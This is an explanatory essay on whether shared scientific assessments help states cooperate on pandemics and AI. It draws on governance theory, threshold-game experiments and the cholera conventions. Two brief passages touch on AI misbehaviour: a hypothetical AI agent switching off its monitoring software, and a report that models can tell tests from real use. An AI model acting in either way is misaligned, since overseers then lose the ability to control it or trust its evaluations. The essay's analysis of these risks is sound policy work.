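# Shared scientific assessment as a basis for cooperation on pandemics and AI

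## What a shared scientific assessment is meant to do

A shared scientific assessment is a report in which experts from several countries give governments a common account of what they know about a danger, what they dispute and what nobody yet knows. Governments have commissioned such reports on the ozone layer, climate change and, since 2023, artificial intelligence. The idea is that states that accept the same facts will find it easier to agree on what to do. Pandemics and AI are useful to compare in examining this idea because states had very different means of dealing with each danger when it emerged.

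When news of a new coronavirus spread in January 2020, states already had a health agency, the World Health Organization (WHO), a United Nations body to which nearly every country belongs. They also had a reporting treaty, the International Health Regulations, revised in 2005. It requires a government to notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may threaten other countries. The treaty also lets the WHO's Director-General declare a "public health emergency of international concern", the formal alarm, and recommend measures. Scientists in different countries had common ways to test claims. Laboratories on different continents could sequence the virus, compare their sequences and use the same chemical test for infection. Epidemiologists argued about the reproduction number (the average number of people one infected person infects), but they agreed on what it meant and what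 sort of data would settle the argument.

AI had no counterpart to any of this when governments met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 for the first AI Safety Summit. They mainly discussed general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as those behind chatbots. A few months earlier, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had reviewed international bodies' work on this kind of AI. It found early attempts at expert consensus at bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and the G7. It also found some initial technical standards, but little oversight or certification. The paper warned that any scientific commission on advanced AI would have limited research to work from.

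Pandemics and AI also differ in who holds the data. Health ministries and public laboratories hold much of the data on an outbreak, so a treaty that binds governments can cover it, but in AI the companies hold the data. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a late 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that industry produced 51 of the most notable models of 2023 and universities 15, while the major developers published almost nothing on the effects of their products. A copy of the health treaty would therefore bind the wrong party unless governments first got the information from the companies.

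### Loss of control and the missing common test

The lack of common tests is probably the most damaging of these gaps for a scientific assessment. One example is loss of control, a danger that governments discussed at Bletchley. The term roughly means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, but official wordings differ. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents this definition alongside a narrower one from one of the two expert assessments of AI now addressed to governments. In that assessment, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining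 it.

If an AI agent switched off its monitoring software and engineers needed an hour to stop it, that could well count as an incident under the European wording but would not under the other. Two governments using these different wordings would report different totals even if both counted correctly.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that a search of writing on AI and of other safety-critical industries found no definition of loss of control clear and common enough for many parties to act on. National testing bodies also differ in how much priority they give loss of control. Korea's AI Safety Institute includes it in its mandate, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works mainly on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose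 AI* (2026).

Competent laboratories that sequence the same virus sample should get the same answer, but AI testing has another difficulty. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a reassuring result in the laboratory may not hold outside it.

### Authority without power

A person or body has epistemic authority when others believe what it says on a question of fact because of its expertise, though it has no power to compel them. A court can order a factory to close even if the owner thinks the judge is wrong, but a toxicologist's finding of poison in the factory's waste water matters only to the extent that someone with power believes it.

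The WHO influences governments partly through legal duties but mostly through the evidence and advice it provides. The International Health Regulations require governments to report potential international health emergencies, but the WHO's recommendations are not binding, and it cannot fine a government or send inspectors into a country without its consent. The International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have no power to compel governments to act, and the International AI Safety Report does not recommend policies.

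Law can require a health ministry to hand over its case counts, but it cannot make a foreign government believe them. More legal power would not necessarily help the scientists either. If a finding automatically triggered trade restrictions, the states that stood to lose would have a strong reason to contest the finding itself.

### Epistemic communities

The usual account of how people with no power to compel can still change what states do comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, started from officials who face an unfamiliar technical problem and cannot tell where their own country's interest lies. They turn for advice to what Haas called an epistemic community: a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that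 policy needs. Its members may come from several disciplines, but they share four things:

- values, which give them a reason to act in public affairs;
- beliefs about causes, from which they work out what each possible policy would lead to;
- tests of validity, that is, criteria for weighing evidence and accepting or rejecting it;
- a policy enterprise, meaning a set of practices directed at certain problems in the conviction that human welfare will gain.

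A lobby can have the values and the policy aims. What it usually lacks is a test of validity that could go against it.

In the process that Haas described, uncertainty leads officials to turn to experts. When a policy's success depends on what other states choose, and officials can only partly estimate its consequences, they need more than raw data to understand how the problem works and what each course of action would lead to. Experts may then tell them where the national interest lies, or describe the problem in a way that lets officials work it out for themselves. Governments persuade one another, and their policies converge. If the experts meanwhile gain posts in ministries and international secretariats, the habit of cooperation can continue even after the balance of power that first allowed it has changed.

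Haas concluded that the distribution of power still strongly influences how far states follow experts. John Ikenberry, a contributor to the special issue, studied the economists behind the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War and found that experts could agree only in areas removed from day-to-day politics. The contributors compared policymakers' beliefs over time, and compared countries with and without an active expert community. This design is sensible, but the governments that invite experts in may be the ones that already want to cooperate. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most research on epistemic communities had covered only groups of scientists, and only one case at a time. Single cases can show that experts sometimes sway governments, but not how often.

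Specialists in infectious disease fit Haas's description fairly well, at least in their values and their tests. It is less clear whether AI specialists do. An ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), summarised in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), describes the AI safety community as an epistemic community with close networks, its own jargon and an outsized influence on policy. It also warns of a monoculture. That community has its roots in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously). But it is only one part of the expertise on AI, and many researchers outside it reject its beliefs about causes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) collects points of agreement among a wider group of AI researchers from across the world.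 They agree on which safety research should come first, but people can agree on that while disagreeing completely about the size of the danger.

### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Haas was interested in who the experts are. Researchers studying environmental assessments took up the more practical question of why governments use some assessments and ignore others. The standard reference is *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), in which David Cash and colleagues found that efforts to put science to use are more likely to work when they strengthen salience, credibility and legitimacy together. An earlier working paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), defines the three qualities at length.

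Information is credible if the user finds it scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is relevant, or salient, if it bears on a choice the user still has to make. It is legitimate if the user thinks the process that produced it was unbiased and fair, and took their concerns into account. Each audience makes these judgements for itself, so one government can find a report credible while another finds the same report worthless.

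A simple example from the working paper shows when each quality matters. With one scientist and one official, the main difficulty is relevance, since the scientist has to learn what the official needs to know. If a second scientist contradicts the first, the official must decide whom to believe. If a second official with other interests joins, the two officials can argue over who framed the problem and whose concerns counted. An international assessment involves many scientists and nearly two hundred governments, so it has all of these difficulties at once.

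Cash and colleagues argue that an assessment that falls too low on any one quality tends to fail, however well it does on the others. Their example for relevance is the Global Biodiversity Assessment. The parties to the biodiversity convention had little interest in the questions its scientists had chosen, and largely ignored it. Their example for legitimacy is the assessment of cod stocks off Newfoundland. The official estimates drew on catch data from the offshore fleet and had no way to include the falling catches that inshore fishermen saw. The inshore fishermen called the process unfair. The stock then collapsed, so in this case the unfair process had also left out important evidence.

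Increasing the credibility, relevance or legitimacy of scientific work can reduce another of these qualities, as happened in conventional crop breeding. Scientists kept farmers out of their trials because farmers' participation would have made the experiments impossible to standardise, and the scientists might have lost their professional standing. The results were credible, but they were less relevant because the new varieties did not suit local conditions and lacked the taste and storage qualities that farmers wanted. They were also less legitimate because farmers had no say in the process. The international maize and wheat centre, CIMMYT, has since experimented with breeding crops alongside farmers, and has had to look for a balance between their needs and the rigour of the trials.

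Like the farmers, government officials who help to draft an assessment can steer it towards their own questions and will find it harder to disown, but outsiders may suspect that politics shaped the findings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has accepted this trade-off by letting governments approve its summaries line by line. The qualities do not always conflict. Including scientists from developing countries, for instance, can improve both the evidence and the perceived fairness. Cash and colleagues admit that they have no formula for balancing the qualities. They studied water management on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, crop breeding and North Atlantic fisheries. None of these was a fast-moving emergency or a technology over which great powers compete, so applying the scheme to pandemics and AI is reasoning by analogy.

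### The chain from agreement to action

For an assessment to affect cooperation, experts have to agree, and governments have to believe them, see a shared interest, and act. Each of the later sections tests one or more of these four steps. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of happening, given that the earlier ones had happened, all four would happen about 41 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The 80 per cent is only an illustration, but an assessment can be likely to succeed at each step and still be more likely than not to have no effect on cooperation.

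Experts can reach a consensus without agreeing on the answer. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* notes that a consensus could be as simple as agreeing on what nobody knows. This is useful because it stops each government from picking the expert who suits it, though it gives governments less to act on than agreement on the answer would.

Most officials cannot check the science themselves. Cash and colleagues observe that they instead judge an assessment by who took part, how the work was done, and whether the organisation has been right before. Those who dislike an assessment's implications play up whatever uncertainty it contains. A government may therefore decide first where its interest lies and then find reasons to doubt the experts who disagree.

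Governments that believe the same facts may not see a shared interest. Two states can agree entirely about a virus and still compete for the same vaccine doses. With AI the conflict could go deeper, since Ho and colleagues expect the geopolitical benefits of AI development to make states reluctant to regulate it. In a table matching international functions to aims, they mark building consensus on opportunities and risks as serving safe development and use, but not managing geopolitical risk. These entries are the judgement of eleven researchers, several of them at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, rather than experimental findings. The worry is still fair, because an accurate account of how powerful AI has become might persuade a government to compete harder.

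In deciding when to act, governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. If they act before the evidence is in, they may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Better evidence eases this dilemma but does not guarantee that anyone will act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that some prominent AI incidents of the past year were of kinds that researchers had for years predicted and known how to mitigate. Market incentives alone had not been enough to prevent them.

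Cooperation can also happen without an assessment, so it is hard to tell when an assessment caused it. A government that closes its schools a week after a WHO warning may have acted on the warning, its own scientists' advice, or television footage of hospitals in a neighbouring country.

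## How scientific uncertainty affects cooperation in theory and in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can tell some groups of people exactly where a danger lies, tell other groups only roughly, and compare what the groups do. They can therefore isolate the effect of the information, which is difficult when a government may have acted for other reasons. However, the participants are students playing for a few euros, not governments. Most of the experiments simulate climate change. They are based on a game-theoretic model in which some kinds of scientific uncertainty destroy cooperation and others have little effect.

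### The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game

Suppose two countries can each pay 3 for a measure that gives each of them a benefit of 2. If both pay, each receives 4 and gains 1 overall. If only one pays, it loses 1 and the other gains 2. Each country does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so neither pays and both gain nothing. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that the measure works only if both countries pay, and is then worth 5 to each. A country that expects the other to pay should pay too, because it then gains 2 instead of nothing. A country that expects the other not to pay should keep its money. This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, one where both countries pay and one where neither does. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no country can do better by changing only its own choice. Talking helps a great deal in this game,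 because a country that promises to pay, and is confident that the other will too, does best by keeping its word, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it would do best by breaking it.

### A threshold that everyone knows, and one that nobody knows

Fear of a catastrophe can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, but only if countries know fairly well where the catastrophe begins. The economist Scott Barrett set out this theory in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013). A simplified version can be worked out with arithmetic alone.

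Suppose ten countries can each spend up to 10 units on preventing a catastrophe. If their total falls short of a threshold, the catastrophe happens and each country loses 20 units. Suppose also that everyone knows the threshold is 50. If each country gives 5, they prevent the catastrophe. This outcome is stable because a country that withheld its share would save 5 but lose 20. Everyone giving nothing is also stable, because one country acting alone can add at most 10, which would be wasted. All ten prefer giving 5 to losing 20, so they need only be confident that the others will give their share. They may still haggle, since unequal shares that add up to 50 are also stable.

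If scientists can say only that the threshold lies between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, each unit that a country gives makes the catastrophe one percentage point less likely. That is worth 20/100 = 0.2 to the giver but costs it 1, so no country gives anything, whatever it expects of the others. The countries are back in a prisoner's dilemma, because each unit is worth 0.2 to all ten countries, or 2 in total, and if every country gave its full 10, each would lose 10 instead of 20.

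More generally, if the possible thresholds span a range of width W, each unit given within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/W and saves the giver an expected 20/W. This exceeds the cost of 1 only if W is below 20. With a range from 45 to 55, for example, W is 10 and each unit returns 2. The countries can then settle on giving 5.5 each, which rules out catastrophe. A country that withheld its whole share would save 5.5 but face a 55 per cent chance of losing 20, an expected loss of 11. With a range from 35 to 65, each unit returns only about 0.67, so no country gives. Narrowing the range from a width of 100 to 30 would therefore remove most of the uncertainty without changing what any country does.

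Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not have this effect. If the threshold is again known to be 50 and the loss can be anything from 10 to 30, still averaging 20, a country that withholds its 5 saves 5 but loses 20 on average, so giving 5 each remains stable. When countries know the threshold, the last unit needed to reach it prevents the catastrophe, however large, whereas under an uncertain threshold each unit only slightly reduces the probability of catastrophe. The argument assumes that countries care only about averages. It also requires an average loss of at least 5, because below that a country would do better to withhold its contribution.

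One inference from the model is that a scientific panel can do more for cooperation by working out where a danger begins than by refining estimates of how bad it would be. This holds only if the danger has a threshold.

### Testing the theory on students

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the theory on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The students played in groups of ten, with ten groups for each of four versions of the game. Each player could buy up to 10 cheap poker chips at €0.10 each and up to 10 expensive ones at €1 each, and put them into a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pool fell short of the threshold, each player lost an additional sum, which was €15 in the basic version. Each player also had €20 that could not be spent on chips, so that nobody would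 lose money overall. The instructions did not mention climate change.

Before buying any chips, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding. When the threshold or the loss was uncertain, a computerised spinning wheel determined its value after everyone had paid.

| What the players knew beforehand | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips per group |
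|---|---|---|
| Threshold 150, loss €15 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| Threshold 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss €15 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss between €10 and €20 | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

The stakes were substantial for an afternoon's work. Under the rules, a player in a group that gave 15 chips each would go home with €32.50, compared with €16 for a player in a group that gave nothing and lost €15 each. In each of the two groups that failed despite knowing the threshold, a single player had given far less than promised.

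Groups that did not know the threshold also proposed higher targets than groups that did (166 chips on average against 152), and their members pledged slightly more each (15.8 against 14.7). They then gave about half of what they had pledged. When players knew both the threshold and the loss, 98 per cent gave at least what they had pledged, compared with 18 per cent when only the threshold was uncertain. In a questionnaire, players described their proposals as a way to get others to contribute, so an ambitious joint target is weak evidence that those who set it intend to meet it.

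The theory predicted that groups facing an uncertain threshold would give nothing, but they gave nearly 80 chips. Many players bought only their ten cheap chips, which cost them €1 in total.

The result on the size of the loss applies less widely than it seems to, because even the smallest possible loss, €10, was about twice what a player could save by holding back the five expensive chips in an equal share. No player had reason to think the catastrophe might be too mild to be worth preventing. In earlier work that Barrett and Dannenberg mention, the catastrophe struck only with some probability, and groups succeeded much less consistently. Governments that suspect a danger is imaginary are in a different position from players who know they will lose at least €10 if the catastrophe strikes.

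Because the players knew nothing of climate change, Barrett and Dannenberg regard their results as equally applicable to other dangerous thresholds. Their examples include space debris, fish stocks and the use of antibiotics, which past a certain level can make a disease resistant to drugs. Extending the argument to pandemics requires a further inference. An outbreak has a sharp threshold, since it shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Governments can close schools and restrict travel, but they do not know exactly how much of this is needed to reach that threshold.

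### How narrow the uncertainty has to be

The theory predicts a sudden change in behaviour as the range narrows. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with five versions of the same game and 500 students, again in groups of ten. The versions differed only in the width of the range, and the threshold averaged 150 chips in each.

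The formula for the dividing line is X/(c − b), where X is the loss to each player, c is the cost of an expensive chip, and b is the payment a player receives for each chip they give, whatever the outcome. In the simplified example this was 20/(1 − 0) = 20. In the experiment it was 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8, so cooperation should be possible when the range is 10 chips wide but not when it is 20.

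| Threshold (chips) | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down where the formula predicted. In the 145 to 155 version, the six groups that did not make themselves safe still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. With a range only 10 chips wider, no group escaped. The figures for the known threshold and the widest range match those of 2012 exactly, so the later paper probably reuses those groups, and the two papers should not count as independent confirmations.

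How precise an assessment has to be depends on the stakes, so 10 or 20 chips are not a general guide. Cooperation can withstand more uncertainty when the potential loss is larger or prevention is cheaper. But in other settings too, scientific progress may have no visible effect on cooperation for a long time and then a large one. Loss of control over AI currently seems far from the point where that large effect would come, because governments have no common definition of it and scientists therefore have no agreed quantity to estimate a range for.

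Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that science alone will get countries to cooperate. Early signs of a climate tipping point may be false alarms, may not appear at all, or may come too late to act on. They would rather have countries change the incentives to cooperate, for instance by restricting trade with countries outside a treaty, as the ozone agreement did.

### When nobody knows the odds

In both experiments, the players knew that every value in the range was equally likely, but scientists often cannot provide probabilities. Economists call uncertainty "risk" when people know the probabilities and "ambiguity" when they do not, and most people dislike ambiguity more.

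*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011) compared cooperation under known and uncertain thresholds. The experiment put 300 students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account ended below the threshold, everyone lost 90 per cent of the money they had left. Ten groups knew that the threshold was €120. For the others, it could be any multiple of €20 from €0 to €240, and a volunteer drew a ball at the end to determine it.

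Two sets of groups knew how many balls there were for each value. For one set the balls clustered around €120, and for the other they were spread evenly. The other two sets did not know these numbers. For one, the players had unwittingly added balls to the clustered distribution by each choosing a colour. For the other, a student in another room had distributed 50 balls however he or she liked, without knowing what they were for. The experimenters did not know the odds in these two cases either, so players had no reason to suspect a trick.

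All ten groups that knew the threshold collected at least €120. Two groups in ten reached that amount under each set of known odds. When the odds were unknown, one group reached it with the colour-choice method and none did with the student's distribution.

These counts understate how well groups cooperated when the odds were known. With the balls spread evenly, the best total for the group was only €100, because beyond that point the players were paying more and more to protect less and less, so a group that stopped there had not failed to cooperate. Comparing what the players proposed with what they gave provides clearer evidence. Average proposals were close to €120 in every version, but only one of the 40 groups that faced an uncertain threshold collected what its members had proposed.

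A group's early contributions mattered a great deal when the odds were unknown. With the student's distribution, the worst group put in €6 in the first round and €26 over the whole game, while the best put in €14 in the first round and €118 overall. Players looked at what others gave first when deciding how much to give. Groups that shared the burden equally also gave more. Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that early action and fairness become very important under uncertainty. They add that a fair division is harder to recognise among real countries, each of which tends to favour the principle that costs it least.

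They also list earlier experiments in which uncertainty about the threshold helped cooperation, either when the uncertainty was moderate or when the prize was valuable enough. Experiments therefore often, but not always, find that threshold uncertainty harms cooperation. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports that in earlier experiments people cooperated more when facing an uncertain threshold than when there was no threshold at all. Warning people that a threshold exists therefore seems to help, even when its location is uncertain.

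### Whether early warnings restore cooperation

Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's games faced the same uncertainty throughout, but governments usually start with great uncertainty and learn more over time. Hurlstone, White and Newell therefore ran a ten-round game, much like that of Dannenberg and colleagues, in which players received better information halfway through.

The experiment had 240 participants, recruited at the University of Western Australia and divided into groups of six, with ten groups for each version. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. After five rounds, an unexpected message narrowed the range to $84–$156 for some of these groups and to $108–$132 for others.

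The average chance of avoiding catastrophe was 90 per cent when players knew the threshold and 42 per cent when they did not know it and received no warning. It was 38 per cent after the vaguer warning and 61 per cent after the precise one. The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but with so few groups, the increase from 42 to 61 per cent in the chance of avoiding catastrophe was not statistically significant.

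The uninformed groups' 42 per cent chance of escape was close to the best they could have achieved. By Hurlstone and colleagues' calculation, a perfectly cooperative group facing a range of $0 to $240 would have given about $107, for a 44 per cent chance of escape. The uninformed groups gave $101 on average. Uncertainty hurt them mainly by making full safety too expensive. The results under the vaguer warning are better evidence of a failure to cooperate. With the range narrowed to between $84 and $156, the best course for the group was to pay the full $156 and be safe, but the average group paid only $109.

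Even with the precise warning, most groups gave too little to be certain of avoiding disaster. Certainty required $132 per group, or $22 per person, but groups gave about $124 on average and only two in ten reached $132. Most groups aimed for the middle of the range. If every value in the range is equally likely, that means accepting a 50% chance of disaster to save about $2 per person.

A warning can also bring worse news than expected, as when climate scientists come to think that the danger begins nearer 1.5°C of warming than 2°C. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2026) tested this online with 750 people in groups of five, with 25 groups in each version of the experiment. Each player had 40 tokens. Some groups were first told that the threshold lay between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway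 through that it lay between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155.

Both warnings made people give more, but neither made groups more likely to reach 150 tokens than groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the beginning. Without a warning, 28 per cent of groups reached 150, compared with 28 per cent with the looser warning and 36 per cent with the tighter one. These differences could easily be due to chance. Lack of time was part of the problem, because groups had typically aimed for about 60 tokens in the first half and could add at most 100 in the second. To reach 150, they had to give almost everything they could in every remaining round.

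More surprisingly, only 64 per cent of groups that knew from the start that the threshold was exactly 150 reached it, whereas every group with a known threshold of 100 succeeded. Hurlstone and colleagues believe that this is the first experimental evidence that certainty may not be enough when reaching the threshold requires a large effort. The small gain from cooperating may explain the result. A player who gave an equal share of the 150 tokens contributed 30 of the original 40 and kept 10, while a player in a group that gave nothing kept 4. Each player therefore had to risk 30 tokens, relying on four strangers to contribute as well, for a gain of 6.

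### When ignorance helps

So far, better information has either helped cooperation or made no difference. Some economists have argued that it can do harm, because countries may learn from it which of them have little to gain from an agreement. Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, argued that countries are more alike before the facts are known than afterwards, and that similar countries find it easier to cooperate. Negotiating early can therefore be better, and better science may leave the group as a whole worse off.

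In a paper with the same main title, Finus and Pintassilgo (2010) explain the model and generalise it. Every country benefits from every other country's prevention, and the cost of prevention rises with the square of the amount. Treaty members choose the amount that is best for all members together, while each outsider chooses the amount that is best for itself.

Suppose three countries value each unit of total prevention at 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and supplying y units costs a country y²/2. Before they learn which country has which value, each expects a value of 2 per unit. If all three join the treaty, each supplies 6 units, the total is 18 and each expects a net gain of 2 × 18 − 18 = 18. If one leaves, the other two cut back to 4 units each and the leaver supplies 2, for a total of 10. The leaver's expected net gain is 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, the same as if it had stayed, so the treaty holds,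 but only just.

The treaty fails if the countries learn their values before they decide whether to join. The country with a value of 1 would get 18 − 18 = 0 inside the treaty. If it left, the other two would supply 5 units each and it would supply 1, which would give it 11 − 0.5 = 10.5, so it leaves. The country with a value of 2 then leaves too, because it would get 9.5 in the remaining pair and 10 outside it. Learning their values early therefore reduces total prevention from 18 units to 6, and the three countries' combined gain from 54 to 29.

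This result depends on several assumptions. The treaty must still bind countries after they learn their true values, since a country that finds its value is 1 would want to leave. Side payments would also change the result. To stay in the treaty, each of the three countries must receive at least what it could get by leaving, a total of 10.5 + 18 + 22.5 = 51. The treaty yields 54, so the winners can pay the losers and still come out ahead. Finus and Pintassilgo find that with such payments, and with ten or more countries, learning the facts first gives the best result.

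They also find that ignorance has no advantage when countries are unsure how large the benefits are but know that everyone's will be the same. Other models give different results even in this case. Ulph, Pintassilgo and Finus (2018), in *Uncertainty, Learning and International Environmental Agreements*, review work with simpler cost assumptions in which learning about a shared danger usually lowers the countries' combined payoff. They then show that learning instead raises it for most parameter values if countries are sufficiently averse to risk. Fujita, in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, extended Na and Shin's model to any number of countries and found no significant difference between negotiating before and after learning.

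These conclusions are theoretical and depend on assumptions that nobody can check for a real negotiation. The basic point is still sound, and it is consistent with the threshold experiments because it concerns a different kind of uncertainty. Uncertainty about where a danger begins weakens each country's reason to contribute, while uncertainty about who will suffer most gives countries with different interests a reason to insure one another. The same scientific report might reduce both kinds of uncertainty, making agreement easier in one way and harder in the other.

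The inference for pandemics is that it is better to agree on rules for sharing samples and vaccines before an outbreak, while no government knows whether it will be the one that needs them. It is probably too late to do much of this for AI, because governments already know roughly which countries have the leading companies.

### What the laboratory leaves out

The players in these experiments believed what they read. They could watch the wheel spin or see a volunteer draw the ball, and no rival laboratory told them that the range was wrong. The experiments therefore test only the later steps between scientific agreement and common action, namely what people do with a fact once they have accepted it. Whether governments would accept the fact depends on the credibility and legitimacy that Cash and colleagues wrote about, which the experimenters had without needing to earn them.

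Players in these experiments also had equal means and faced the same loss, so an equal split was the obvious fair share, such as 15 chips each in Barrett and Dannenberg's games. Hurlstone and colleagues describe another experiment, with rich and poor players and a known threshold, in which groups did much better when the rich could pledge to make up for the unequal start. Countries differ in many more ways than wealth, and some may expect to suffer less from a catastrophe than others.

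It is also unclear how much experiments on students or online volunteers can tell us about ministers, who spend other people's money and answer to voters or a party. No one knows which laboratory numbers correspond to a real danger, either. Hurlstone and colleagues write that they cannot say whether a range of 100 tokens resembles the uncertainty that countries face over the climate.

For AI, the experiments' most important omission is probably that players gained nothing by getting ahead of one another. A player who held back kept a few euros but did not become more powerful than the rest. In the earlier example with ten countries and a threshold of exactly 50, a country that withholds its 5 loses 20. Suppose that withholding also gives it a lead over its rivals that it values at 16. It now gains 21 and loses 20, so it withholds, and the safe outcome is no longer stable even though every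 country knows exactly where the catastrophe begins. This extension is an inference and the 16 is invented, but better science about the threshold would not remove that incentive.

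## Historical cases: cholera, smallpox, ozone and climate

In 1989 the economist Richard Cooper used the history of cholera to argue that states are unlikely to cooperate against a danger until they agree on what causes it. The cholera case partly supports his argument. Smallpox, the ozone layer and climate change complicate it, because the order of scientific agreement and political action varied among them.

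### Cholera

Cholera is a bacterial disease that spreads mainly through water contaminated with faeces and can kill within a day. It spread from India and struck Europe severely from around 1830. Mediterranean ports held ships from infected places in quarantine, sometimes for weeks, and each state set its own rules. Merchants who lost money through the delays urged their governments to act internationally, according to *The globalization of public health* (Fidler, 2001). In 1851 twelve states met in Paris for the first International Sanitary Conference. Each sent a doctor and a diplomat with one vote apiece, so a country's two delegates could vote against each other.

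The doctors disagreed about what caused cholera. Contagionists thought travellers carried it from place to place, so quarantine might stop it. Anticontagionists blamed local conditions such as miasma, the foul air from filth and decay, so they considered quarantine useless and wanted cities cleaned up instead. The conference lasted almost six months and included long speeches on theories of disease (Huber 2020, *Pandemics and the politics of difference*). It produced a draft convention that hardly any state ratified. The organisers of the next conference, in 1859, invited only diplomats to avoid the scientific debates, but that meeting produced no working treaty either.

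In 1883 the German physician Robert Koch went to Egypt to study a cholera outbreak and then to Calcutta, where he isolated the cholera bacterium in early 1884. In 1892 states meeting in Venice agreed on the first sanitary convention to take effect, which covered ships passing through the Suez Canal. Three more conventions followed by 1897, and a single treaty replaced all four in 1903.

In *Can Nations Agree*, a 1989 book mainly about economic policy, Cooper drew a lesson for finance ministers from the history of cholera. The states of 1851 all wanted to keep cholera out at the least cost to trade, but they disagreed about which measures would achieve this. Quarantine had a certain cost, and a government that blamed local filth for the disease expected no benefit from it. On his account, cooperation had to wait until scientists had settled the cause, and then came fairly quickly. Cooper thought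 that economic policy faced a similar obstacle, and his essay *To Coordinate or Not to Coordinate?* gives examples of governments that disagree about how their economies work. The essay adds that governments may also agree on a theory that is wrong, and then their coordination fails.

The main objection to Cooper's account is that states did not choose their theories on the evidence alone. Quarantine cost Britain more than any other state because it had the largest merchant fleet and ruled India, and Huber describes Britain as arguing for anticontagionism in line with its political and commercial interests. The historian Sheldon Watts identifies a sharp reversal in British policy in mid-1868, when the government turned against measures such as quarantines and cordons. British officials had still used both during an epidemic in northern India in 1867, following new scientific findings. The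 Suez Canal, which would make delays to ships from India far more expensive, opened in 1869.

The dates also count against a simple version of Cooper's argument. Most delegates at the Constantinople conference of 1866 already accepted that people carried cholera out of India, yet no treaty followed for 26 years. The Rome conference of 1885 failed even though Koch attended as a German delegate. France and Germany, though bitter rivals, both wanted to limit British power, and Britain withdrew from the debates. Some scientists were also still unconvinced in 1892. In October of that year, nine months after the Venice conference, the Munich hygienist Max von Pettenkofer drank a broth of cholera bacteria to show that they could not cause an epidemic by themselves, and he had only mild symptoms.

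Even so, trade interests cannot be the whole explanation, because Britain's interest in fast shipping was just as strong in 1892 as in 1885. Part of what had changed was probably that an agreement would now disrupt shipping less. Once doctors knew what they were looking for and how soon an infected person fell ill, inspectors could sort ships into healthy, suspect and infected ones, disinfect where necessary and let most of them pass. Britain could accept this far more easily than the old quarantines. Fidler makes a similar point when he writes that germ theory let diplomats shape better-informed rules. Science seems to have helped more by making a compromise acceptable to Britain than by refuting its argument.

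British scepticism about quarantine had grounds beyond self-interest. Huber reports that the Mediterranean quarantine system of the 1830s had largely failed to stop cholera. Fidler adds that in many Western countries domestic sanitary reform did more than the treaties to reduce deaths from infectious disease in the early twentieth century. In 1894 Koch called the cholera treaties superfluous because each country should stamp out the disease for itself. Hamburg's epidemic of 1892 was a good example. The city piped unfiltered river water to its inhabitants and lost more than 8,000 of them to cholera, while neighbouring Altona, which filtered its water, largely escaped.

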